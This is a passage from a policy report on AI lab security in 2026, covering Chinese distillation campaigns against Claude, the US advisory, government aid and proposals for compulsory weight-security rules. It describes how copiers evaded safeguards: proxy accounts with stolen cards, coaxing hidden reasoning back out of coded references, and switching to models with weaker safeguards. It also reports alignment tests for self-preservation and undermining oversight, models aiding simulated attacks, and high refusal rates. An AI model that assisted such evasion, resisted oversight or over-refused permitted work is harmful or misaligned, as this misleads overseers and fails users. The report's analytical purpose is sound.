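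In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect model-copying campaigns. Later that month, the White House also accused China of industrial-scale distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the practice let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

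### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes new campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gives totals for five of them, but over different periods, so the last column of this table shows the daily average for each, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
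| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Not every exchange became training data, since some of the companies also used Claude to write software or grade the output of other models.

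Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Alibaba's operators added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a lab that identifies one proxy network may uncover several campaigns.

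Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. They also recovered Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's service returns a coded reference in place of the full reasoning, so a later request can continue from where the model stopped. The two companies saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

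SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Zhipu's campaign is the best argument for cooperation between labs. The company first tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to an older Claude model and to another American lab's leading model, which its employees thought had weaker safeguards. When only one lab improves its defences, the copier may just switch to a competitor's model and still build a model that competes with both labs.

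### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

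Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's report. This overlap gives the accusations some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on the labs' own records. The advisory says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until late September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1, one of the two models that Sonnet 4.5 supposedly helped to train, months earlier. The mistake is a reason to be careful with the details, but it does not undermine the whole accusation.

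The agencies recommend better detection, subtle changes to the answers given to suspected copiers, and intelligence sharing among model developers, cloud companies and resellers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as accounts that never go idle and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once. It also reports the advice that labs can move suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them.

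Secretly giving customers worse answers is risky when detection makes mistakes. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a lab's detector flags 95 percent of copiers and 1 percent of honest customers. Only about 9 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to copiers. Suppose the copiers also use a second lab, whose detector is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes. If both detectors flag the same customer, the chance that this customer is a copier rises to about 90 percent.

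These numbers are invented, but they show how sharing can make it safer to act on a suspicion. To recognise the same customer, the labs need to compare details such as payment cards or network addresses. Sharing these details could expose honest customers' private information, and proxy services change them often. The advisory calls for involving cloud companies and resellers, some of which are outside the Forum. This makes sense because copiers spread their requests across many services.

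### China's defence

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. In the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique and that developers around the world, including American ones, use it. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

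Chinese officials had taken a similar but softer position in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. An American official said they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both call distillation legitimate when a developer uses its own models or has permission, and Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. Some Chinese researchers have described their distillation work openly. In 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a paper on training an Alibaba model with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1.

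But the defence does not address the stolen cards, false identities and hidden forwarding that Anthropic describes, which would be wrong even if everyone accepted distillation. China also has reasons to object to the forwarding. The requests that Moonshot sent to Claude included surveillance data from a user who Anthropic thinks is probably linked to the Chinese military, and working passwords from large Chinese companies. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the forwarding gave an American company information that Beijing would want to protect.

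### Copied answers and copied weights

Unlike a thief with the weights, a company that distils a model needs its own model, computers and engineers to use the answers it collects. The lab can also stop the copying by closing the accounts used for it, although it can't get back the answers it has already given.

Two-party authorization does not stop distillation, because distillation does not require access to the weights. An egress limit does not help either. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges carried 8 kilobytes of text (roughly 1,300 words), the campaign would total about 1.2 terabytes, or 13 gigabytes a day. That is less than half a percent of the 3 terabytes a day that a service with 100 million users might send out.

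Measures against distillation also do little to stop a thief who has reached the weights. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and asks some of them to prove their identity, but someone with a stolen copy can run the model privately and read all of its reasoning. One useful overlap is skill at finding groups of fake accounts, which would slow an attacker who smuggles weights out in ordinary answers and needs accounts to receive them.

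Success against distillation is therefore little evidence that a lab's weights are safe. Preventing distillation and protecting weights both matter for public safety, however, because a distilled model, like a stolen one, can lack safeguards. Meserole told Congress that when such models are freely available, criminals can use the models' hacking skills with no one to stop them.

### Why this was easier to share

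A lab risks little by warning others about distillation. The warning can consist of account patterns, network addresses and typical requests, which show how the copier operates but not how the lab protects its systems. Publicity also does little harm, and may even reflect well on the lab, since companies copy good models.

A lab that reports an attempt to steal its weights has more to lose. A useful warning might have to explain how the intruder got in, what they reached and why the alarms failed. Competitors could use those details to win over worried customers, and if the details leaked, another attacker could use them too. The lab may also not yet know whether the intruder is still in its systems.

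The members also had the same opponents, all outside the group, and the US government encouraged them to work together. Companies worried about antitrust law may find it easier to justify exchanging evidence of fraud than discussing their products, though Meserole still asked for clearer guidance on what they may share. No company had to delay a model or slow its research, and each could expect to gain commercially if the copying stopped.

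### Whether the sharing works

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Its May brief credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document gives the number of warnings or describes an attack that a warning stopped.

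Anthropic's September report contains a more specific example, though it concerns fraud. The operator of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to write as invented people, and other companies' models to suggest replies and create pictures. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave the other companies the details directly. This shows that labs do warn each other and don't always need the Forum to do it.

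The number of distillation attempts is a poor measure of whether sharing works. Alibaba's campaign reached its very large total after the companies had begun to share information about detection. Sharing may have failed, but it may also have helped Anthropic find more of the campaign or kept Alibaba from copying even more. A fall in the numbers would be just as ambiguous, because copiers might have given up or learned to hide.

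The Forum could publish better evidence without helping attackers by reporting each year how many warnings members sent in each category, how long they typically took to arrive and how many led recipients to change their defences. For protecting weights, the most useful figure would be the number of warnings about attempts to steal them, since none of the examples made public so far clearly involves such an attempt. A count of zero would need an explanation, because it could mean that members had seen no attempts or that they had not shared what they saw.

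## US government help for labs, and proposals to make security compulsory

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn each other only about attacks they have noticed, and foreign intelligence agencies are good at hiding theirs. The US government spies on those agencies, so it sometimes knows about an attack before the target does. So far, the government has done more to test new models for dangerous abilities than to protect their weights, and no federal law sets a minimum standard for that protection.

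### What only a government can offer

The clearest example is classified intelligence. Suppose an American agency has broken into a foreign hacking unit's computers and learns that the unit controls a small company that maintains a lab's cooling equipment. The lab can't detect this from its own records, because the hackers haven't yet used the company's access. A warning from the agency would let the lab cut off that access before they do.

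The agency may hesitate to send that warning, because if the lab drops the supplier the next morning, the hackers may guess that somebody is reading their files. Most lab employees also lack the security clearance to hear the details. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* suggests classified briefings, modelled on an existing programme for operators of critical infrastructure, and unclassified warnings that more people can read.

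Governments also employ people who break into foreign networks and know of software flaws that private testers don't. Nevo's proposed sprint would have these government hackers attack the labs every three months. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, also lists government penetration tests among the help labs could use. Such a test is most useful if the agency explains how it got in. But an agency that wants to keep using a flaw abroad may report only that it succeeded, so the lab would learn that it has a problem but not how to fix it.

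Vetting is a third kind of help. A company can check a job applicant's public records, references and whatever the applicant discloses, but a government can also compare the applicant's history with intelligence files. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to existing government vetting programmes. Thiergart's objections to official clearances, such as the long wait, would also apply to this vetting.

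Counter-intelligence officers can also act on what they find in ways a lab cannot. Google, for example, could not have prosecuted Linwei Ding itself. If a foreign agent approaches a researcher, a lab can warn its staff or dismiss someone, but the FBI can investigate the agent, look for other people the agent has approached and make arrests.

### Programmes for testing and for protection

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023 under Paul Nakasone, who is now on OpenAI's board. The centre works with companies and publishes advice. Its 2024 guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, is mainly for organisations that run AI systems developed elsewhere, but Mitch and colleagues found that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on it, among other standards. Of the federal bodies that deal with AI companies, the centre is the closest to the foreign intelligence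 that labs need.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mostly does a different job. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025)). In September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)), and the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the documents about its work still call it CAISI.

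CAISI has agreements with five labs. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Labs may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

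Like Irregular's capability tests, these evaluations do not show whether a thief could copy a model. Finding out would require inspecting the lab's networks, staff and buildings, but news reports often call both kinds of work "AI security".

| Programme | Main purpose | Effect on the security of weights |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI Security Center | Advice and partnerships with industry | Direct, if labs use its advice or warnings |
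| CAISI's agreements with five labs | Testing what models can do | None directly, but results can show which models need more protection |
| The White House's confidential framework of August 2026 | Testing the hacking ability of models before release | None directly, and government access creates another route to guard |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws, ordered in June 2026 | Finding and repairing flaws in widely used software | Indirect, since intruders have fewer flaws to use |
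| Work by NIST and CAISI on data centre security | Draft guidance and standards | Direct, if labs adopt the results |

CAISI would struggle to take on lab inspections on top of its current work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. In April one director lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing reports on models.

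Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. A White House official said this was because coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Critics worry that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass a company. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

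### The confidential framework of August 2026

The White House framework originated in an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order required several agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

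An earlier draft of the executive order reportedly allowed 90 days. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House had invited executives to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others objected overnight. The final text rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The order's stated aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft, but it does not direct any agency to help labs guard their weights. Its most specific security terms require suitable protection against intruders and insiders when the government has access to covered models. These terms matter because a model with few safeguards on a government network would attract the same spies as the original, but the terms do not protect the copies at the lab.

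On 4 August, officials discussed the finished framework with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The government had no plan to publish it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), and had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that only participating companies can see the details. Even some of those companies were unsure which models the government would review, people told reporters for a story carried by the local news site KQ2.

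Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer who knows the test questions can train a model to do badly on them, and a list of what the government can't detect would help attackers. Semafor's *View*, a commentary, suggests that the testing mainly gives the government an early look at new hacking tools, which it would want to keep private anyway. But the government could publish the rules on who must be tested and how it protects its access without revealing the test questions. Small labs that have never seen the rules can't prepare for them, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy.

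The framework would also exempt models whose developers publish the weights (PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*). This exemption would be sensible in a rule about theft, because nobody needs to steal a file that anyone can download, but it is harder to defend in a test for dangerous hacking ability, because criminals can use open models too.

In late September, the heads of several leading companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal tests, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. Trump called the promises "morally binding" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The checks are meant to show that models behave as intended. The outside auditors could also examine how a lab protects its weights, but the accord, as publicly described,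 doesn't require this.

### Proposals after Claude Mythos

While the White House was still considering what to order, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published a memo of proposals called *After Mythos*. In it, Rosen and Covino took Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview as a sign that other models with dangerous abilities would soon follow. Brianna Rosen is the former White House official who later said that Anthropic and OpenAI had not fully reached SL3. Unlike the June order, the memo puts the theft and sabotage of models first.

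It proposes that the NSA's AI Security Center extend its partnership with industry to frontier developers and to the data centres that hold their weights. The NSA already offers defence contractors free services, such as blocking connections to internet addresses it knows are malicious. At an AI lab, for example, a program on an infected machine might try to contact its controller abroad. The lab's monitoring would show an ordinary request to an unfamiliar address, but the NSA could recognise the address from its own intelligence, block the connection and tell the lab which machine made the request, without revealing how it knew.

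Including data centres matters because many labs rent their computers. If only the lab took part, the NSA might miss an intruder who entered through the data centre's own maintenance network. The service would be voluntary, and it would not catch an employee carrying out a drive or attackers using an address the NSA has never seen. The lab would also have to let a spy agency see some information about its traffic.

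The second proposal is a small pilot for secure inference, which means running finished models under very strong protection. Government agencies and companies would use it to learn what advanced measures cost and whether they work. RAND later concluded that such a facility is possible with proven technology, which makes the pilot look more practical. A small site would also limit the damage from mistakes.

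Rosen and Covino want the government to speed up standards for high-security data centres and research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware. They would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the central point for threat information about AI, with channels for sharing it with companies at suitable classification levels. They also want CAISI to have a basis in law and at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget.

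CAISI's testing agreements appear to cover models that a company plans to release, but the most capable models may stay inside the company for months or permanently. Rosen and Covino propose that CAISI test those too. These tests would also measure danger, but officials could learn from them which unreleased weights a foreign state would most want. The Cipher Brief article warns that Chinese hackers could otherwise know more about a lab's unreleased models than American officials do.

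### Security rules in other industries

All of this help is voluntary. Other American industries have had compulsory security rules for decades, and Mitch and colleagues studied these rules for lessons. They count seven sets, though their overview lists eight. They also interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, mainly about which measures labs find hardest and where the government could help.

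| Rules | Who runs them | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Homeland Security | Cybersecurity guidance went more than ten years without an update, and the legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Electricity grid | An industry body, with federal approval | Some companies ignored voluntary rules until a 2005 law allowed penalties |
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Operators report problems, and inspectors concentrate on serious or repeated ones |
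| Classified work by contractors | Defense Department | Detailed rules leave little doubt, and deliberate leaks can lead to prison |
| Other sensitive defence information | Defense Department | Contractors certified themselves, and a 2019 audit found basic protections missing |
| Cloud services for government | A federal authorisation programme | Delays led some agencies to use services without approval |
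| Health records | Health Department | Covers over a million organisations, while the number of investigators fell by 30 percent |
| Payment cards | An industry council | Some automated scanners missed known flaws, so insecure companies received certificates |

The cases suggest that rules need four things to work: an organisation with enough power and expertise, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for failing to comply. A weakness in any of these can undermine the rest. The health rules, for example, carry heavy penalties, including prison for the worst violations, but for years the department relied mostly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.

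Self-assessment worked badly in defence contracting too. Contractors had told the Defense Department that they met its requirements, but auditors found that some lacked multifactor login or didn't handle known flaws properly. The department now requires independent assessments for many contracts. The draft SL5 standard lets a lab's own security chief certify its buildings, so labs could also overstate their compliance, especially as its rules are much harder to meet than the fairly ordinary ones set for defence contractors.

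Rule-makers also have to choose how much detail to prescribe. A detailed rule might require two people to approve every request for the weights. An inspector can check this quickly, but a lab could comply using approvers who never read the requests. A rule about outcomes might instead require that no single employee be able to copy the weights. This lets the lab use better technology as it becomes available, but inspectors may disagree about whether the lab has done enough. Mitch and colleagues found that several regimes combine the two approaches, with fixed rules for basics such as access control and more freedom elsewhere.

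In many regulated industries, inspectors not only punish violations but also explain what a requirement means for a particular site and help managers improve their plans. AI labs could benefit from this help if the inspectors knew more about state attackers than the labs did. Otherwise, the labs would spend time educating the inspectors.

Few of the people interviewed for the study were current lab employees, and some federal experts declined to take part because a new administration was taking office. Public data on security was too scarce to show which regime prevents the most breaches, so the study has better evidence on whether companies follow rules than on whether the rules stop spies. None of the eight cases shows that regulation can get an industry to SL4 or SL5.

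### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to apply these lessons to AI developers. The strictest would need a new law requiring developers of high-risk models to register them and submit security plans to a new institute in the Commerce Department. Inspectors would visit, government teams would try to break in, and the institute could impose fines or suspend operations. They rate this option highest for security because it covers every high-risk developer and could require defences against states, but it would also cost the industry the most.

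The government could instead make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. This needs no new law, and a company that dislikes the terms can choose not to sell to them. Outside assessors would check the developer, which could lose its authorisation to sell to agencies if it didn't meet the requirements. But a lab that earns little from government contracts would have little reason to accept strict rules, and the theft of its weights might be just as dangerous.

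A third option is to leave certification to an industry body. Its members would know which measures are practical, but they would also decide how strictly to judge themselves. The Frontier Model Forum already includes most of the relevant companies and has written security guidance, but it does not certify anyone. To certify companies against that guidance, it would need outside audits and a willingness to expel a member that helps fund it.

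The fourth option is voluntary cooperation, in which the government helps with standards, intelligence, penetration tests and vetting. It places the smallest burden on companies and is closest to what existed in December 2026, although the government had by then put more effort into testing models. Mitch and colleagues expect it to improve security only in particular areas and at companies that volunteer.

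If three labs have equally capable models and only two reach SL4, a thief will try the third. The public then faces nearly the same danger as if none had improved, even though two labs paid for the work. Payment card companies and electric utilities set common rules partly because one careless member could harm all the others.

### What the law requires

Some laws already deal with the security of weights. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give each model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. A company that signs it must specify the kinds of attackers its defences are meant to stop, including outside groups and insiders, and then adopt security measures suited to those threats. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone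 can download.

The code gives the company considerable freedom to decide which other attackers to expect, so it does not clearly require protection against a top-priority state operation. But the Act allows the European Commission to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The main duties in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A lab that promises SL4 but delivers SL3 breaks the law, even though its weights are safer than those of a lab that complies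 by promising and delivering SL2.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A quiet theft by a foreign government would probably not qualify. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Its requirements are due to take effect in January 2027.

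The federal government may try to stop states from enforcing such laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order on federal preemption of state AI laws (Lathrop GPM, *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law on its own, but Congress could override state laws and courts could strike them down. If Congress overrode them without passing a national standard, American law would no longer specifically require labs even to explain how they protect their weights.

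### Why labs may spend too little

The main argument for making security compulsory is that a lab pays for its own security but bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $2 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $8 billion, and a security programme costing $300 million a year would cut the annual chance of a theft from 10 to 5 percent. The programme would save society as a whole an expected $500 million a year, which justifies its cost, but only $100 million of that would go to the lab, so the lab would lose money on it.

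Fines can close this gap, but only if they are large enough. In this example, the lab would be $200 million better off each year without the programme. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, the fine would have to reach $400 million to change its decision. California's maximum for a single violation is a tiny fraction of that. Under the EU's rules, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

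Making labs pay afterwards for harm from a stolen model would work poorly against spies because, unlike regular inspections, it depends on the victim discovering the theft and connecting it to the harm. If a state copies a model in secret and uses it years later to attack a hospital, nobody may ever be able to prove where the model came from.

Competition makes the problem worse, as Nevo also argued. Mitch and colleagues point out that common rules reduce the fear of falling behind if each company trusts that its competitors face the same checks. Compulsory rules could therefore give executives who already want better security an assurance about their competitors that they cannot get by acting alone.

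Labs have their own reasons to protect weights, and voluntary effort can be substantial. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers and delayed a training run, though no law required it. But in ratings reported in December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI scored above SL3.

### The costs of compulsion

Security rules are usually easier for large companies to bear. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.5% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 50% for one earning $100 million. Strict rules could therefore shield the largest labs from competition. Applying the rules only above a threshold of model ability or company revenue helps, but a small company can also train a dangerous model, and thieves may prefer to target it because its defences are weaker.

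Rules can also become outdated quickly. The chemical industry's guidance went a decade without an update, and AI labs have completely changed how they work in less time than that. A rule written for researchers with laptops may make little sense once AI agents make most of the requests for the weights. Labs would still have to comply with it, and might treat passing the inspection as proof that they are secure.

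A regulator that collected every lab's security plans would be as attractive a target as a security firm that several labs share. Chinese hackers have already broken into one government agency, the State Department. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive plans at the lab and taking away only their own conclusions.

Making security compulsory could also harm openness. A general duty to protect weights would conflict with publishing them, so lawmakers would have to exempt open models or ban the most capable ones. The EU code's exemption does not resolve this conflict, because it covers only models that are already less capable than an open competitor. A law could also require supervised access for outside researchers, so that labs could not use the law as an excuse to keep them out.

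Outside auditors might reduce the burden on government. Former Trump adviser Dean Ball and former Biden adviser Ben Buchanan, who now advises Anthropic, have called on Congress to require third-party audits of developers' safety claims (Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*). In October 2026, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's new AI task force, suggested that auditors could report on security to a company's board while officials kept the power to verify and enforce (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The agreement across party lines is encouraging, but neither idea has become law. Auditors would also have to be skilled enough to find the weaknesses that a state's hackers would find, and few people have that skill.

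### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Any of these arrangements would give the government more power over the labs, and a 2026 dispute showed why a lab might worry about how officials would use it. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to remove its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses to keep out suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems.

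Later in the year, the government temporarily blocked two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. Access returned after weeks of negotiations, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting by the Greek news site Reporter.gr. A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases and said all cooperation was voluntary. A company that has just had two models blocked may not consider its cooperation voluntary. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* points out that firms with federal contracts may also feel unable to refuse a voluntary review.

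The dispute matters for the security of weights because the NSA, the agency best placed to warn Anthropic about foreign spies, belongs to the Defense Department and so answers to the official who had called the company a risk. To get the most from the NSA's help, Anthropic would have to reveal where its defences are weak, which employees have access and perhaps some of its network traffic. Officials could use this information to protect the company, or to pressure it the next time it refused a request.

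The government has its own reasons to distrust the labs. Officials may think it wrong for a private company to decide which lawful military operations its software can support. They may also be reluctant to share secret intelligence with a company they expect to oppose them in public.

Anthropic and the government continued to cooperate after the ultimatum. In May, three months later, the Commerce Department described its testing agreement with Anthropic as ongoing. The company attended the August meeting and signed the September accord, and the NSA helped write the advisory that supported Anthropic's complaints about distillation. However, these activities required much less of Anthropic than opening its defences to inspection would. Each was also voluntary, so Anthropic could have withdrawn if it thought officials were abusing its trust.

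A lab could not withdraw from a compulsory system, and a regulator that could suspend it over a security failure could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Lawmakers could make such threats harder by giving inspections to an agency that buys no AI, forbidding that agency to share its findings with the military's purchasing staff, and letting labs challenge a suspension in court. CAISI's small budget and growing ties to the White House make it a weaker candidate for this role than it could have been. Even a well-designed regulator would solve only part of the problem, because only the intelligence agencies can supply classified warnings, and a lab that wants them has to deal with the NSA.

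## Whether security cooperation has led to wider safety cooperation

Rival labs share warnings about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, and some of their security staff have helped draft the SL5 standard. Since August 2025, several of the same companies have acted together on wider safety questions, such as how their models behave and how fast they should build new ones. People who favor starting with security expect it to lead to this kind of wider cooperation. But labs worried about their own models might have started talking about safety without first cooperating on security.

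### What would count as evidence

If safety cooperation followed security cooperation, that would be weak evidence that one led to the other, because both could have the same cause. Better evidence would be a person, channel or contract from the security work that labs later used for a harder kind of cooperation. For example, two labs might use their contacts for reporting hackers to share findings about a model that deceives its testers. Their lawyers might also copy terms from an information-sharing agreement into an agreement to delay releases.

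Finding that labs had reused a security channel for wider safety cooperation would be stronger evidence that security work made such cooperation easier than seeing joint statements would be. Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that security work helped. Labs might well issue joint statements after a frightening summer anyway, so suppose the chance of such statements is 90 percent if security work helped and 80 percent if it didn't. Seeing them raises the estimate only to 53 percent. Outsiders could easily miss a reused channel because labs keep much of their contact private, so suppose the chance of finding one is 40 percent if security work helped and 5 percent if it didn't. Finding one would raise the estimate to 89 percent, while finding none would lower it only to 39 percent.

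The table lists the main joint acts, along with two proposals that single companies made to the rest of the industry.

| Date | Who acted | What they agreed or proposed | Binding? | Link to earlier joint security work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | To test each other's models and publish the results | No lasting commitment | None apparent |
| July 2026 | Over 1,200 lab employees | To ask the US government for help with ways to slow AI development | No | None apparent, though a security incident came first |
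| August 2026 | OpenAI and supporting organisations | Principles for defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks | No | Is itself security work |
| September 2026 | Six companies, at the White House | Internal controls, audits and regular meetings on standards | Only "morally" | None apparent |
| 22 November 2026 | Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI | Common limits on how capable models may become | No | None apparent, but a possible link to the September accord |
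| 30 November 2026 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | A law on testing and limits, plus a delay at Anthropic | No | None apparent, though protecting weights was one reason for the delay |
| 5 December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | A joint statement on weaknesses in cryptography | No | Is itself security work |

### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, helped them do harm, tried to preserve themselves or could undermine human oversight (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Each company relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other, and they exchanged results before publishing them in August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

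Anthropic and OpenAI each let the other publish unflattering results about its models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks or make drugs. In OpenAI's tests for false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time (The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*).

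A company that risks embarrassment by letting a rival test its models gives that rival some evidence that it is a reliable partner. But the risk was modest, because the models were already on sale and other researchers could test them too. Neither company tested the other's unreleased models, and Anthropic could not use tests that required a model's private reasoning.

Both companies had signed the Forum's information-sharing agreement a few months before the exercise, so the order of events fits the argument that security cooperation led to safety cooperation. However, Bowman and colleagues present the exercise as part of their alignment team's effort to develop a young science, and the researchers worked through the ordinary developer interface. The exercise tested how models behave, not how well either company protects its weights, despite The Decoder's headline. It also came before the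 labs' best-known security cooperation, the sharing of information about distillation in 2026.

### The July statement on pacing

On 28 July 2026, lab employees published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing it. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories made no commitments about their own work, and their signatures did not bind their employers.

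The statement's signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. According to a count reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's signed it.

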